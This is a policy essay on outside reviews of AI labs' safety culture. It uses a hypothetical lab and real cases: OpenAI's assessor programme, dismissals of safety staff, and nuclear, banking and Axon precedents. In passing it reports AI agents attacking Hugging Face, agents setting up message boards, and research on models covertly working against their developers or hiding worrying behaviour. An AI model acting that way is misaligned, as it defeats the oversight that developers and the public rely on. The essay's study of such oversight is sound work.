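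Insurers could also appoint and pay the reviewers. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural clients for auditors. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses it would have to cover. If its policy excluded catastrophes or capped coverage at $500 million, it would have little reason to pay for a close look at the risk of losses it didn't cover.

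A mixture may be the most practical for a first review. Larkfield and a foundation could each pay half of the $1 million in advance into an account that neither controls. A small appointment panel with no members from either would draw the reviewers from a published list. Larkfield could object to a reviewer only by citing a tie in the table, and the panel would publish the objection.

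## Access to staff and records, and the right to publish

However carefully an outside panel chooses the reviewers, they will learn little if Larkfield decides what they see. Larkfield's release records listed 41 safety findings from the last week before a launch, and only two led to a delay. If the company had instead picked those two as "representative examples" of how it handles late findings, the records would have been genuine, but the team would have concluded that Larkfield delays launches whenever safety requires it.

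Even an honest selection of documents would leave a lot out, because people write them with a reader in mind. Minutes record the decision but not who was impatient for the meeting to end, and there is no record of a doubt that an engineer decided not to raise.

Incomplete records cause trouble in technical investigations too. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI, after they had pointed out gaps, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. They could spot those gaps in the data they had, but a culture reviewer who receives the minutes of 30 meetings can't easily tell whether minutes from other meetings are missing.

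### What to ask for

A review team at Larkfield would need:

- a full staff list, including contractors, from which it draws its own interview sample;
- private interviews, with no manager, lawyer or observer in the room;
- the calendar of release, safety and incident meetings, and permission to sit in on any of them;
- search access to the chat channels where people discuss releases and incidents;
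- a complete log of release decisions, failed tests and escalations, so that the team picks which ones to follow up;
- contact details for people who left in the past two years.

The staff list has to show each person's department, shift and type of contract. If the team drew 200 names at random from Larkfield's 4,000, it would have about a one-in-five chance of missing a particular group of 30 people. With these details, it can draw names from every group. Random selection also protects the people who talk, because colleagues who see a contractor leaving the interview room can't tell whether she volunteered or the team drew her name. The team should also interview anyone who asks, and mix those people in with the rest.

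The team needs to search the messages itself because it can't know in advance which words matter. If it asked Larkfield for messages about "safety concerns", the company could search in good faith and find nothing about the pathogen filter, because the manager had called the problem "some noise". Staff have a fair claim to privacy in their direct messages, so the team could search only named work channels over a fixed period.

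Former employees don't need a manager's approval to talk to the team, but they may still stay quiet for fear of losing money. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, retreated from a policy that threatened to take back stock options from departing staff who didn't cooperate. Some former employees also hold grudges, and their knowledge goes out of date, so the team should sample from everyone who left, not just those who have complained in public.

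### OpenAI's programme of November 2026

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase. They include Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and Goodfire, which builds tools for looking at what happens inside a model. thezvi, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms at length.

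| Assessor | Task | Extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run at first; the scope of a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring is still open | Findings, after redaction |
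| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce can likewise speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack chat.

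OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It has agreed not to withhold information or request redactions simply because the information is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

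Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

#### How close this is to employee-like access

The assessors can do very little of what an employee can, such as messaging a colleague, looking up last month's argument in the chat archive, or having lunch with someone who is worried. A report from the US broadcaster NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She thinks those conversations are important because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

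Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that it set different terms for each organisation. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

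OpenAI says in its defence that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet. According to Boise State Public Radio, it told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get company statements about things they have learned informally. OpenAI also wants to protect security and confidentiality, and an AI lab's chat archive probably contains many trade secrets. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access", including source code, training data and unreleased models, and adds that OpenAI plans more such work in the longer term.

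The access to models isn't what Altman promised, though it looks deep and no law forced OpenAI to grant it. Apollo also seems to want more. A post listed on Apollo Research's *About Apollo* page on 8 November argued that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to check a lab's safety claims. Eight days later, the company announced a four-month pilot, which it called an ambitious first step.

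### Which of these terms would defeat a culture review

OpenAI designed its programme to test models and safeguards, so it would be unfair to judge it as a culture review. But labs and reviewers will probably copy its terms, some of which would harm a study of people much more than a study of models.

The review's length isn't a serious problem. In four months, a team could finish 200 interviews and watch several releases. Six weeks would be tight, and the team might not see a difficult launch.

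Redaction is also manageable if the company removes only real secrets. Few findings about culture depend on a model's architecture. A reviewer can report, for example, that a committee spent ten minutes on a failed test without describing the test.

Losing the chat archive would harm the review more, because the team would have to rely on what people remember about July, and people tend to remember having been more worried than they were. Minutes and interviews could make up for part of the loss.

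The approved list of interviewees would nearly defeat the purpose of the review, even if OpenAI chose people in good faith. A helpful manager will nominate colleagues who know the subject and explain it well, and these are rarely the night-shift contractors. The rule about unapproved staff would make matters worse, because people who approach reviewers on their own initiative often have the most to tell them. At Larkfield, Priya from the night shift would have to tell the company she wanted to talk before she could say anything of substance.

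The attestation rule would do the most harm. It works tolerably for technical facts. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs. But if 30 people tell a culture reviewer that nobody at the company would dare to delay a launch, the reviewer has no log to check and would have to ask the company to attest that its staff are afraid to do so. The request alone could expose the sources. If it concerned a meeting that only four approved employees had attended, the company could soon guess who had described it.

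OpenAI's worry is reasonable, because an employee may be wrong or may pass on a rumour as fact. Triangulation already deals with this without letting the company decide which claims have enough support. An anonymous survey could also count as independent proof under Apollo's terms, if OpenAI let the assessors run one.

The follow-on project planned for early 2027 comes closer to examining safety culture than the rest of the programme, because Transluce would get information on how test results influence decisions to release a model. If Transluce can choose which decisions to look at and talk to people who argued against the outcome, it could learn a good deal about how OpenAI weighs safety against a launch date.

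### Three dismissals

How freely employees talk also depends on what they think happened to the last people who spoke freely. News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI's stated reason for firing Wang was her access to an executive's email. She says she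 was given this access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said the three employees it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but no specific incidents, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. But OpenAI told NPR, according to the report that KJZZ carried, that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of it. OpenAI also released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

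On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They argued that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. They said that Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood, that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

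The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details private, including the three people's own privacy, and a lab has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets. The three have an interest in having their version believed, but they have given far more detail than OpenAI has. The dismissals probably didn't cause the narrow terms in November, because Balesni says that, in the week he left, evaluators were already haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access.

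#### What this does to the next interview

An OpenAI engineer invited to talk to a culture reviewer would not know whether the dismissed employees or the company is right. If the employees are right, she could lose her job for being open with outsiders. If OpenAI is right, she could lose it for crossing a line that the company considers clear but that three experienced colleagues say they couldn't see. Either way, the cautious choice is to say little and leave out anything that only she could know.

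Reviewers could easily mistake this silence for good news. Suppose that five of the people they interview know about a cancelled safety test, and that the team will report it only if at least two of them mention it independently. If each has a 50% chance of speaking up, the team has an 81% chance of hearing at least two accounts. If fear cuts each person's chance to 20%, the team's chance falls to 26%. Employees who are happy with the company would keep talking as before, so the interviews would make the company look better although nothing had improved.

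OpenAI staff have been willing to speak up as a group. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 of them signed a petition in favour of "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. But describing your own manager to an outside reviewer is riskier than signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI employees can be dismissed at will and could lose lucrative future payouts, and that the company's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

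A review team that started work after such a dispute should ask about it directly. It could ask each person what they believe happened and what they have stopped doing since, and compare how often staff wrote to outside evaluators before and after the dismissals. The team would learn how far the fear had spread, though not whether the company had treated anyone unfairly.

### Who controls the report

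In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. Testers had to submit research publications for written approval. The contracts define confidential information to include the tester's own work, the terms of the contract, and anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business or technology. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy. These contracts covered tests of unreleased models, but the same terms applied to a culture review would make the interview notes, the draft report and the contract's restrictions confidential.

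In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have editorial independence. Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The labs feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The Indian Express reports that they discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. An observer might be acceptable during model testing, but a culture review could not work if a lab employee sat in on its interviews.

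Both companies disputed parts of this. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information as usual, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

Under the terms Anthropic announced for METR in mid-October, the company can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic is also encouraging staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on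 alignment risks. This gives nervous employees some idea of what they are allowed to do.

These terms are much better for a culture review than OpenAI's, but METR is the only evaluator that has them. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish, according to a Reuters report on NDTV. A team of sociologists and psychologists would probably be new to the company and might have to start in that tier.

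An evaluator can also soften a report even when no contract requires it. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring labs from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact. Emphasis can matter as much as the facts in a culture report, though it may matter little in an account of what AI agents did. "Managers listen to late findings but rarely act on them" and "managers rarely act on late findings, though they listen" would give readers rather different ideas of Larkfield.

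### Terms Larkfield could sign

Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, which is one reason outsiders need deep access to examine what the public can't. A contract for a culture review therefore has to protect Larkfield's secrets, the people who talk to the reviewers, and the reviewers' conclusions.

#### Survey results and interview notes

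The team shouldn't publish survey results for any group with fewer than ten respondents. It also has to check what readers can work out by subtraction. Suppose the team reports that 60% of a 50-person department say it is safe to speak up, and that 65% of the 46 who work days say so. Both figures come to 30 people, so readers can tell that none of the four night workers said it was safe. The team should publish only one of these figures.

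If the minimum size would hide a problem in a small group, the team could describe the problem without numbers, or combine the group with others that do similar work. It could also ask the four night workers whether they mind. If they do, the team can still recommend changes to the night shift based on the roster and the alert screen, which don't reveal anyone's opinion.

Interviews need similar care, since removing a name often isn't enough to hide someone's identity. Everyone on Priya's team would recognise "a contractor who closed the alert after 40 seconds". Before the company sees a draft, the reviewers should show each interviewee any passage based mainly on their account and let them ask for changes to details that could identify them.

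The reviewers should keep their notes on their own computers, not Larkfield's. METR's staff at Anthropic use hardware that Anthropic provides, which makes sense for protecting model secrets. But an employer can usually inspect its own laptops, and Larkfield's staff would have to trust the company not to. If a note contains a real trade secret, the reviewer can leave out the technical detail and record what people did about it. The list matching names to notes should be kept separately, and as few people as possible should have it.

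Reviewers can't promise complete secrecy, because a court may order them to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in the week that the company announced its assessors, and the state's attorney general criticised an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro. A lawyer in such a case might well want a culture team's notes. Interviewers should explain this limit before they begin, even though some people will then say less.

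#### Protection from retaliation

Larkfield's chief executive should tell all staff in writing that they may discuss anything with the reviewers except a short list of secrets, such as model architecture and customer data. The letter should also release former employees from any agreement that bars them from talking to the reviewers, and confirm that talking to them won't affect their shares. It wouldn't protect someone who sent the model's code to a newspaper, but an engineer would know in advance that they may describe a release meeting to a reviewer.

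A promise not to retaliate is hard to check if the company isn't supposed to know who took part. An outside lawyer could solve this by holding the list of interviewees. For a year after the report, Larkfield would send the lawyer the names of everyone it dismissed or whose contract it chose not to renew. Suppose there are 120 such people among the 4,000 staff, or 3%. If interviews made no difference, about six of the 200 interviewees would be among them. If there were 15, the lawyer would ask Larkfield to explain its decisions, including some about people who weren't interviewed, to avoid revealing who was.

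This would catch a purge, but not quieter punishments, such as a dull assignment or a missed promotion. It also wouldn't catch a manager who punished one person, so anyone who thought that had happened to them should be able to ask the lawyer to investigate.

#### Corrections, redactions and refusals

Larkfield should have ten working days to read the draft and correct factual errors, with evidence. If it shows that two of the 41 late findings are duplicates, the team should change the number to 39. If it objects to the conclusion that managers almost never delay a release, it can write a reply, which the team can print in full at the end of the report. The team decides on every change and keeps a list of the changes it made, so that anyone who later checks the review can see whether they altered the tone.

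Redactions should cover only the secrets listed in the contract, and the report would mark each one and the kind of secret it protects. If the team and Larkfield disagree about a redaction, someone both had accepted before the review began could read the passage and decide within a week. Without a deadline, a company could delay a report until after a launch or a stock market listing, even if it couldn't block it.

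The report should also list what Larkfield refused. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* makes the general point that evaluators have to be able to explain what they couldn't check, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows this. For a culture review, a useful entry would give the request, the date, the answer and the reason. "The company declined 4 of 204 interviews, all with people who monitor its agents at night" shows readers where to be suspicious, which "The company declined some interview requests" does not. The team should be free to publish the list even if Larkfield ends the review early.

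## How a review gains credibility without legal powers

Larkfield's reviewers can publish a harsh report and list every interview the company refused, but they can't make the company fix the night shift. The chief executive could leave it as it is and launch the next model on time. Private bodies in other industries have had the same problem. American nuclear companies have acted on the findings of one such body for decades, while a gentler one in British banking closed after about eight years.

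### Power companies that inspect each other

The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to following strict government rules. Two months later, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described in detail how it worked.

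After Three Mile Island, the utilities had a selfish reason to cooperate. The accident had turned the public against reactors in general, so a second one anywhere could have ruined them all. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title describes their position well, traces how nuclear safety changed after the accident.

As of 2011, INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write up and review their findings. The visitors understood the work and took good ideas home.

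The teams examine safety culture on every visit and discuss it with the utility's chief executive before they leave, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). They also pass on impressions too subjective for the written report, hoping managers will deal with a problem before it shows up in the plant's figures.

INPO grades each site from 1 (excellent) to 5. At an annual conference, its president reads out every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1 in front of all the guests. In 2011, about 40% of the 66 sites had a 1, and 10% to 15%, or roughly seven to ten sites, had a 3 or 4. The purpose is to help the weak plants rather than to humiliate anyone, and other companies may lend them staff.

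Poor INPO ratings also make insurance more expensive. Utilities insure against damage at their own plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, which charges highly rated plants less. Its staff can read the ratings at INPO's office. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight, and might lose its cover. No utility had tried this by 2011.

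If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though as of 2007 it had never needed to. Later inspections check whether earlier fixes have worked.

INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $1.5 million per site, though that paid for training and other services as well as inspections. Utilities contribute according to how many reactors they own. INPO matches industry salaries so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

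#### How INPO got its way at Peach Bottom

INPO had to earn its authority. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate, so it scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

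People in the industry concluded that INPO had real clout. But the inspectors had been complaining for years before the executives left, and only the NRC could order the reactor to stop. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that during its first 15 years INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems.

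In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had none of these shutdowns. INPO probably contributed to this improvement, but the NRC was also regulating the plants, and utilities were replacing worn equipment, so these figures can't show how much.

Utilities also had a financial reason to listen, since a reactor that keeps shutting down unexpectedly loses money. A lab, by contrast, may make money by ignoring a late safety finding and launching first.

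### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a football-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, where leaking boric acid had eaten away the metal. Nobody was hurt, but one of the three barriers between the fuel and the environment had nearly failed, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island and examined why the NRC had failed to prevent the corrosion.

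Outsiders can't easily know what INPO thought of Davis-Besse just before this, because its plant reports are confidential. NRC (1994) compared INPO's evaluation of the plant with its own inspections and found that they substantially agreed, but that was eight years earlier. The NRC's own opinion in 2002 is public and embarrassing. In April, a month after workers found the cavity, the agency held a public meeting near the plant to present its assessment of the previous year. It had rated Davis-Besse one of the top plants, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a non-profit that monitors nuclear safety.

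Good ratings can make reviewers more likely to neglect an organization. In *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, Schaefer (2002) reports that David Lochbaum, a critic of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, thought inspectors had neglected the nuclear plant for several years because others seemed to need more attention. If a lab did well in its first culture review, its reviewers might likewise postpone the second.

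Later in 2002, someone leaked INPO's confidential report on the corrosion to *The New York Times*. INPO had concluded that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and warned that other plants might have the same problem. The report was blunt, but INPO wrote it after the damage had occurred, and the plant's neighbours learned about it only through the leak.

INPO did change its approach. It told every plant to discuss the case with all its managers and supervisors, assess its own respect for safety from time to time, and investigate anything abnormal that staff couldn't explain. Its teams then checked that plants had done so. In 2005, it based its inspection criteria on eight principles of safety culture.

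Peers can share their industry's blind spots, and the NRC thought it already understood corrosion from boric acid. A team of engineers from other AI labs might similarly see nothing odd about agents setting up message boards if agents did the same in their own labs.

### Self-policing with no regulator behind it

INPO has always worked alongside a regulator that can close a reactor. The Deepwater Horizon commission considered this essential, and gave two examples of industries that policed themselves without such a regulator. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. In 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities promised to manage their toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan,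 and the federal government refrained from regulating it. That same year, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

The commission also warned against letting a lobby group set safety standards. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the oil industry's standards while it campaigned against new regulation. Industry officials told the commission that these standards had come to reflect what almost every company could already achieve, rather than best practice. INPO does not lobby or campaign publicly for nuclear power because doing so would damage its credibility. A review body for AI labs should follow the same rule, even if its members would like it to lobby for them.

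### Seven years of bank surveys

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission called for a professional body for British banking. The chairs of the seven largest banks and building societies asked Richard Lambert to consult on one, and the Banking Standards Board began work in 2015. Firms joined voluntarily and funded it through membership fees, and people from outside the industry always held a majority on its board. It had no power to punish anyone. It became the Financial Services Culture Board (FSCB) in 2021, when it opened its membership to other financial firms (FSCB, *The FSCB has now closed*, 2023).

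Its main tool was a yearly staff survey with 36 core questions. The Financial Services Culture Board gives these figures in its guide to the data:

| Year | Responses | Staff invited | Response rate | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 28,122 | 82,139 | 34% | 22 |
| 2017 | 36,268 | 106,092 | 34% | 25 |
| 2018 | 72,024 | 188,050 | 38% | 26 |
| 2019 | 81,664 | 194,584 | 42% | 29 |
| 2020 | 73,212 | 181,692 | 40% | 31 |
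| 2021 | 45,689 | 129,661 | 35% | 24 |
| 2022 | 41,906 | 122,281 | 34% | 23 |

No AI lab has published anything comparable, but the response rates are well below the 60% to 70% the NRC looks for in an online survey. In most years, about two thirds of invited staff did not respond.

Each firm could see how it compared with the others, but the Board published only combined results and promised not to produce league tables. Beunza and Rahanjam interviewed an executive for *Understanding Best Practice in Industry Self-Regulation* (2023) whose firm checked which quarter of the ranking it was in and compared its own divisions. If a division did badly on honesty, for example, the firm sent its personnel managers to ask why. The Board arranged all 15 interviews for the study, and some were with its own staff and board members, so the interviewees' praise for its work is unsurprising.

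The share of staff who agreed that senior leaders "mean what they say" rose from 62% in 2016 to 73% in 2022, and the share who said that leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% to 68%. Scores on how firms treated their customers hardly changed after 2017. In 2018 and 2019, a closer look at speaking up found that about a quarter of the employees who had wanted to raise a concern in the past year had kept quiet. Of those who raised one, about four in ten felt that nobody took it seriously.

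The surveys may have contributed little to the improvement in leadership. In the same period, new rules made senior managers in British finance personally accountable for their areas. Barclays also last took part in 2019, and NatWest and Santander UK in 2020, so their departure may explain part of the change in the averages. The Financial Services Culture Board did find early signs that firms with better scores had fewer customer complaints and lower financial risk, but warned that the number of firms was small.

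#### Why the Board closed

On 24 January 2023, the Financial Services Culture Board (2023) announced that it would close. It said it was solvent but could not be confident that its income would last the full membership year. Much of its work took many months, and it did not want to start projects it might not finish. It didn't say why its income had become so uncertain. The departure of several large banks from the survey is an obvious possible reason, though a bank could skip the survey and still pay for membership.

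The Board doesn't seem to have closed because its work was poor. The head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the sector, praised the Board in the FCA's *Statement on wind-up of FSCB* and agreed that the job was unfinished. But a bank that left the Board lost only a set of charts, while a utility that left INPO could lose its insurance.

Stricter law can also weaken a voluntary body. The Lending Standards Board, another voluntary body in British finance, announced its closure in 2025 after the largest high street banks withdrew. Credit Connect's *Lending Standards Board announces closure* (2025) reports the banks' argument that the regulator's new Consumer Duty already protected customers enough. If audits become compulsory for AI labs, the labs may similarly say that voluntary culture reviews are no longer necessary.

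### Nine people leave Axon

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an outside AI ethics board with 12 members. In spring 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser, according to The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers*. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced plans to develop such drones to stop mass shootings.

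*Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (MPR News, 2022) reports that Axon's ethics board had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before it announced the drone. Nine members resigned together on 6 June. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), they objected to placing the drones in likely targets in advance and surrounding those places with cameras that streamed live video. They wrote that they had joined to influence the company and had succeeded for a time.

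Axon said the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The company had overridden a formal vote but backed down within hours of the public resignations. The resignations may not have been the only reason, because the announcement had already drawn wide criticism. Smith also described the halt as a pause to explore whether the idea was workable, and did not rule it out permanently.

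Resigning works only once, and those who resign lose their access. It is also more effective when the public can easily understand the dispute. Newspaper readers immediately understood the problem with armed drones in schools, but few would care that contractors at Larkfield have 90 seconds for each alert. Larkfield's reviewers would do better to save a joint resignation for a simple breach of their terms, such as a manager demanding to sit in on interviews. Their contract would also have to let them explain why they left.

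### What each kind of pressure needs

| Pressure | Experience elsewhere | What it would need at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | INPO's secrecy kept people near Davis-Besse from knowing its opinion of the plant | A contract that lets reviewers publish |
| Comparison between firms | Nuclear chief executives hear each other's grades; banks saw how they compared with the group | Several labs that accept the same method |
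| Insurance | Highly rated nuclear plants pay less | An insurer that covers large losses and can read the findings |
| Procurement | Some companies audit the factories that supply them | Customers who would buy from a different lab |
| Investors | None of these bodies relied mainly on them | Shareholders who expect a weak culture to cost them money |
| Follow-up visits | INPO checks earlier findings; BP had a monitor for five years | A return date in the contract |
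| Resignation | Axon halted its drone after nine people left | Respected reviewers who are free to explain themselves |
| Threat of law | The NRC shut Peach Bottom | A government that is able and willing to act |

These pressures are stronger together. INPO's grades inform the insurer, and the insurer's involvement makes the grades matter more. The Banking Standards Board, by contrast, had a reasonable way of comparing firms but almost no other pressure to reinforce it.

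Customers could exert more influence than they do now. Suppose a hospital group spends $30 million a year on Larkfield's models. It could make its next contract conditional on reading the culture review, including Larkfield's response. But this works only if another lab's model is nearly as good. If Larkfield's model were far better at reading scans, the hospitals would probably buy it anyway, without reading the review.

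Investors are harder to predict. A pension fund that plans to hold its shares for 20 years has reason to worry about a disaster, while a fund that plans to sell soon after a stock market listing may prefer a fast launch. Reviewers would have the most influence shortly before a listing, when investors are asking questions and the company most wants a favorable review. That is also when the company has the strongest motive to delay a bad report.

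Follow-up visits are the easiest option to arrange because they are cheap and need no help from insurers or governments. They can't force a lab to do anything, but a chief executive who rejects a recommendation will know someone is coming back to ask about it.

### What AI labs have promised, and what the law requires

Several measures now ask AI labs to accept outside scrutiny. Most concern tests, controls or compliance, and only some touch on culture.

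| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover safety culture? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | It could, since it refers to "safety practices" |
| Illinois law SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 | Only if a lab's own rules do |
| California law SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Partly, by protecting employees who report serious dangers |
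| EU Code of Practice | In use; companies choose whether to sign | Yes, it asks for a healthy risk culture |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed in November 2026; undecided | The state's attorney general blames the company's culture |

#### The White House accord

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed the accord. They agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce them. Koch and two co-authors criticize the accord in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), arguing that labs in a voluntary system will share what they like and hide the rest. They point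 out that OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it.

The accord's wording would allow a safety culture review, but also much narrower work. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements with four assessors support its commitment to independent assessments of its "safety controls". These controls might be filters or monitors, which an assessor can test without asking whether staff are afraid to speak up.

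MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a process review proposed by Apollo Research, in which outsiders would examine what developers noticed at each point in a model's training and what they did about it. If Larkfield's staff had retrained a model five times until its worrying behaviour was no longer visible, the reviewers would find the pattern, and a sociologist could then ask why the fifth attempt had seemed normal.

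Evaluators have little power to insist on better terms. A lab that dislikes one evaluator's terms can try another, whereas nuclear utilities had only INPO. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, although the evaluators' standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take a law.

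#### Illinois and California

From 2028, the Illinois law will require developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit and to publish a summary. But a compliance audit of Larkfield would not have examined the late-night release meeting.

A lab could bring culture within such an audit by making specific promises about it. If Larkfield's policy said that an outside team would survey staff every year and that the company would publish the results, the auditor could check both. But the law may also encourage vagueness, because a company lawyer who knows that every promise will be audited might replace "every year" with "as appropriate".

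California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing their models. It doesn't require an independent audit, but it does protect certain employees who report catastrophic risks. That protection could make some people less afraid to talk to a culture review team, though it was not written for ordinary complaints about fatigue or release meetings that run late.

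#### The European code

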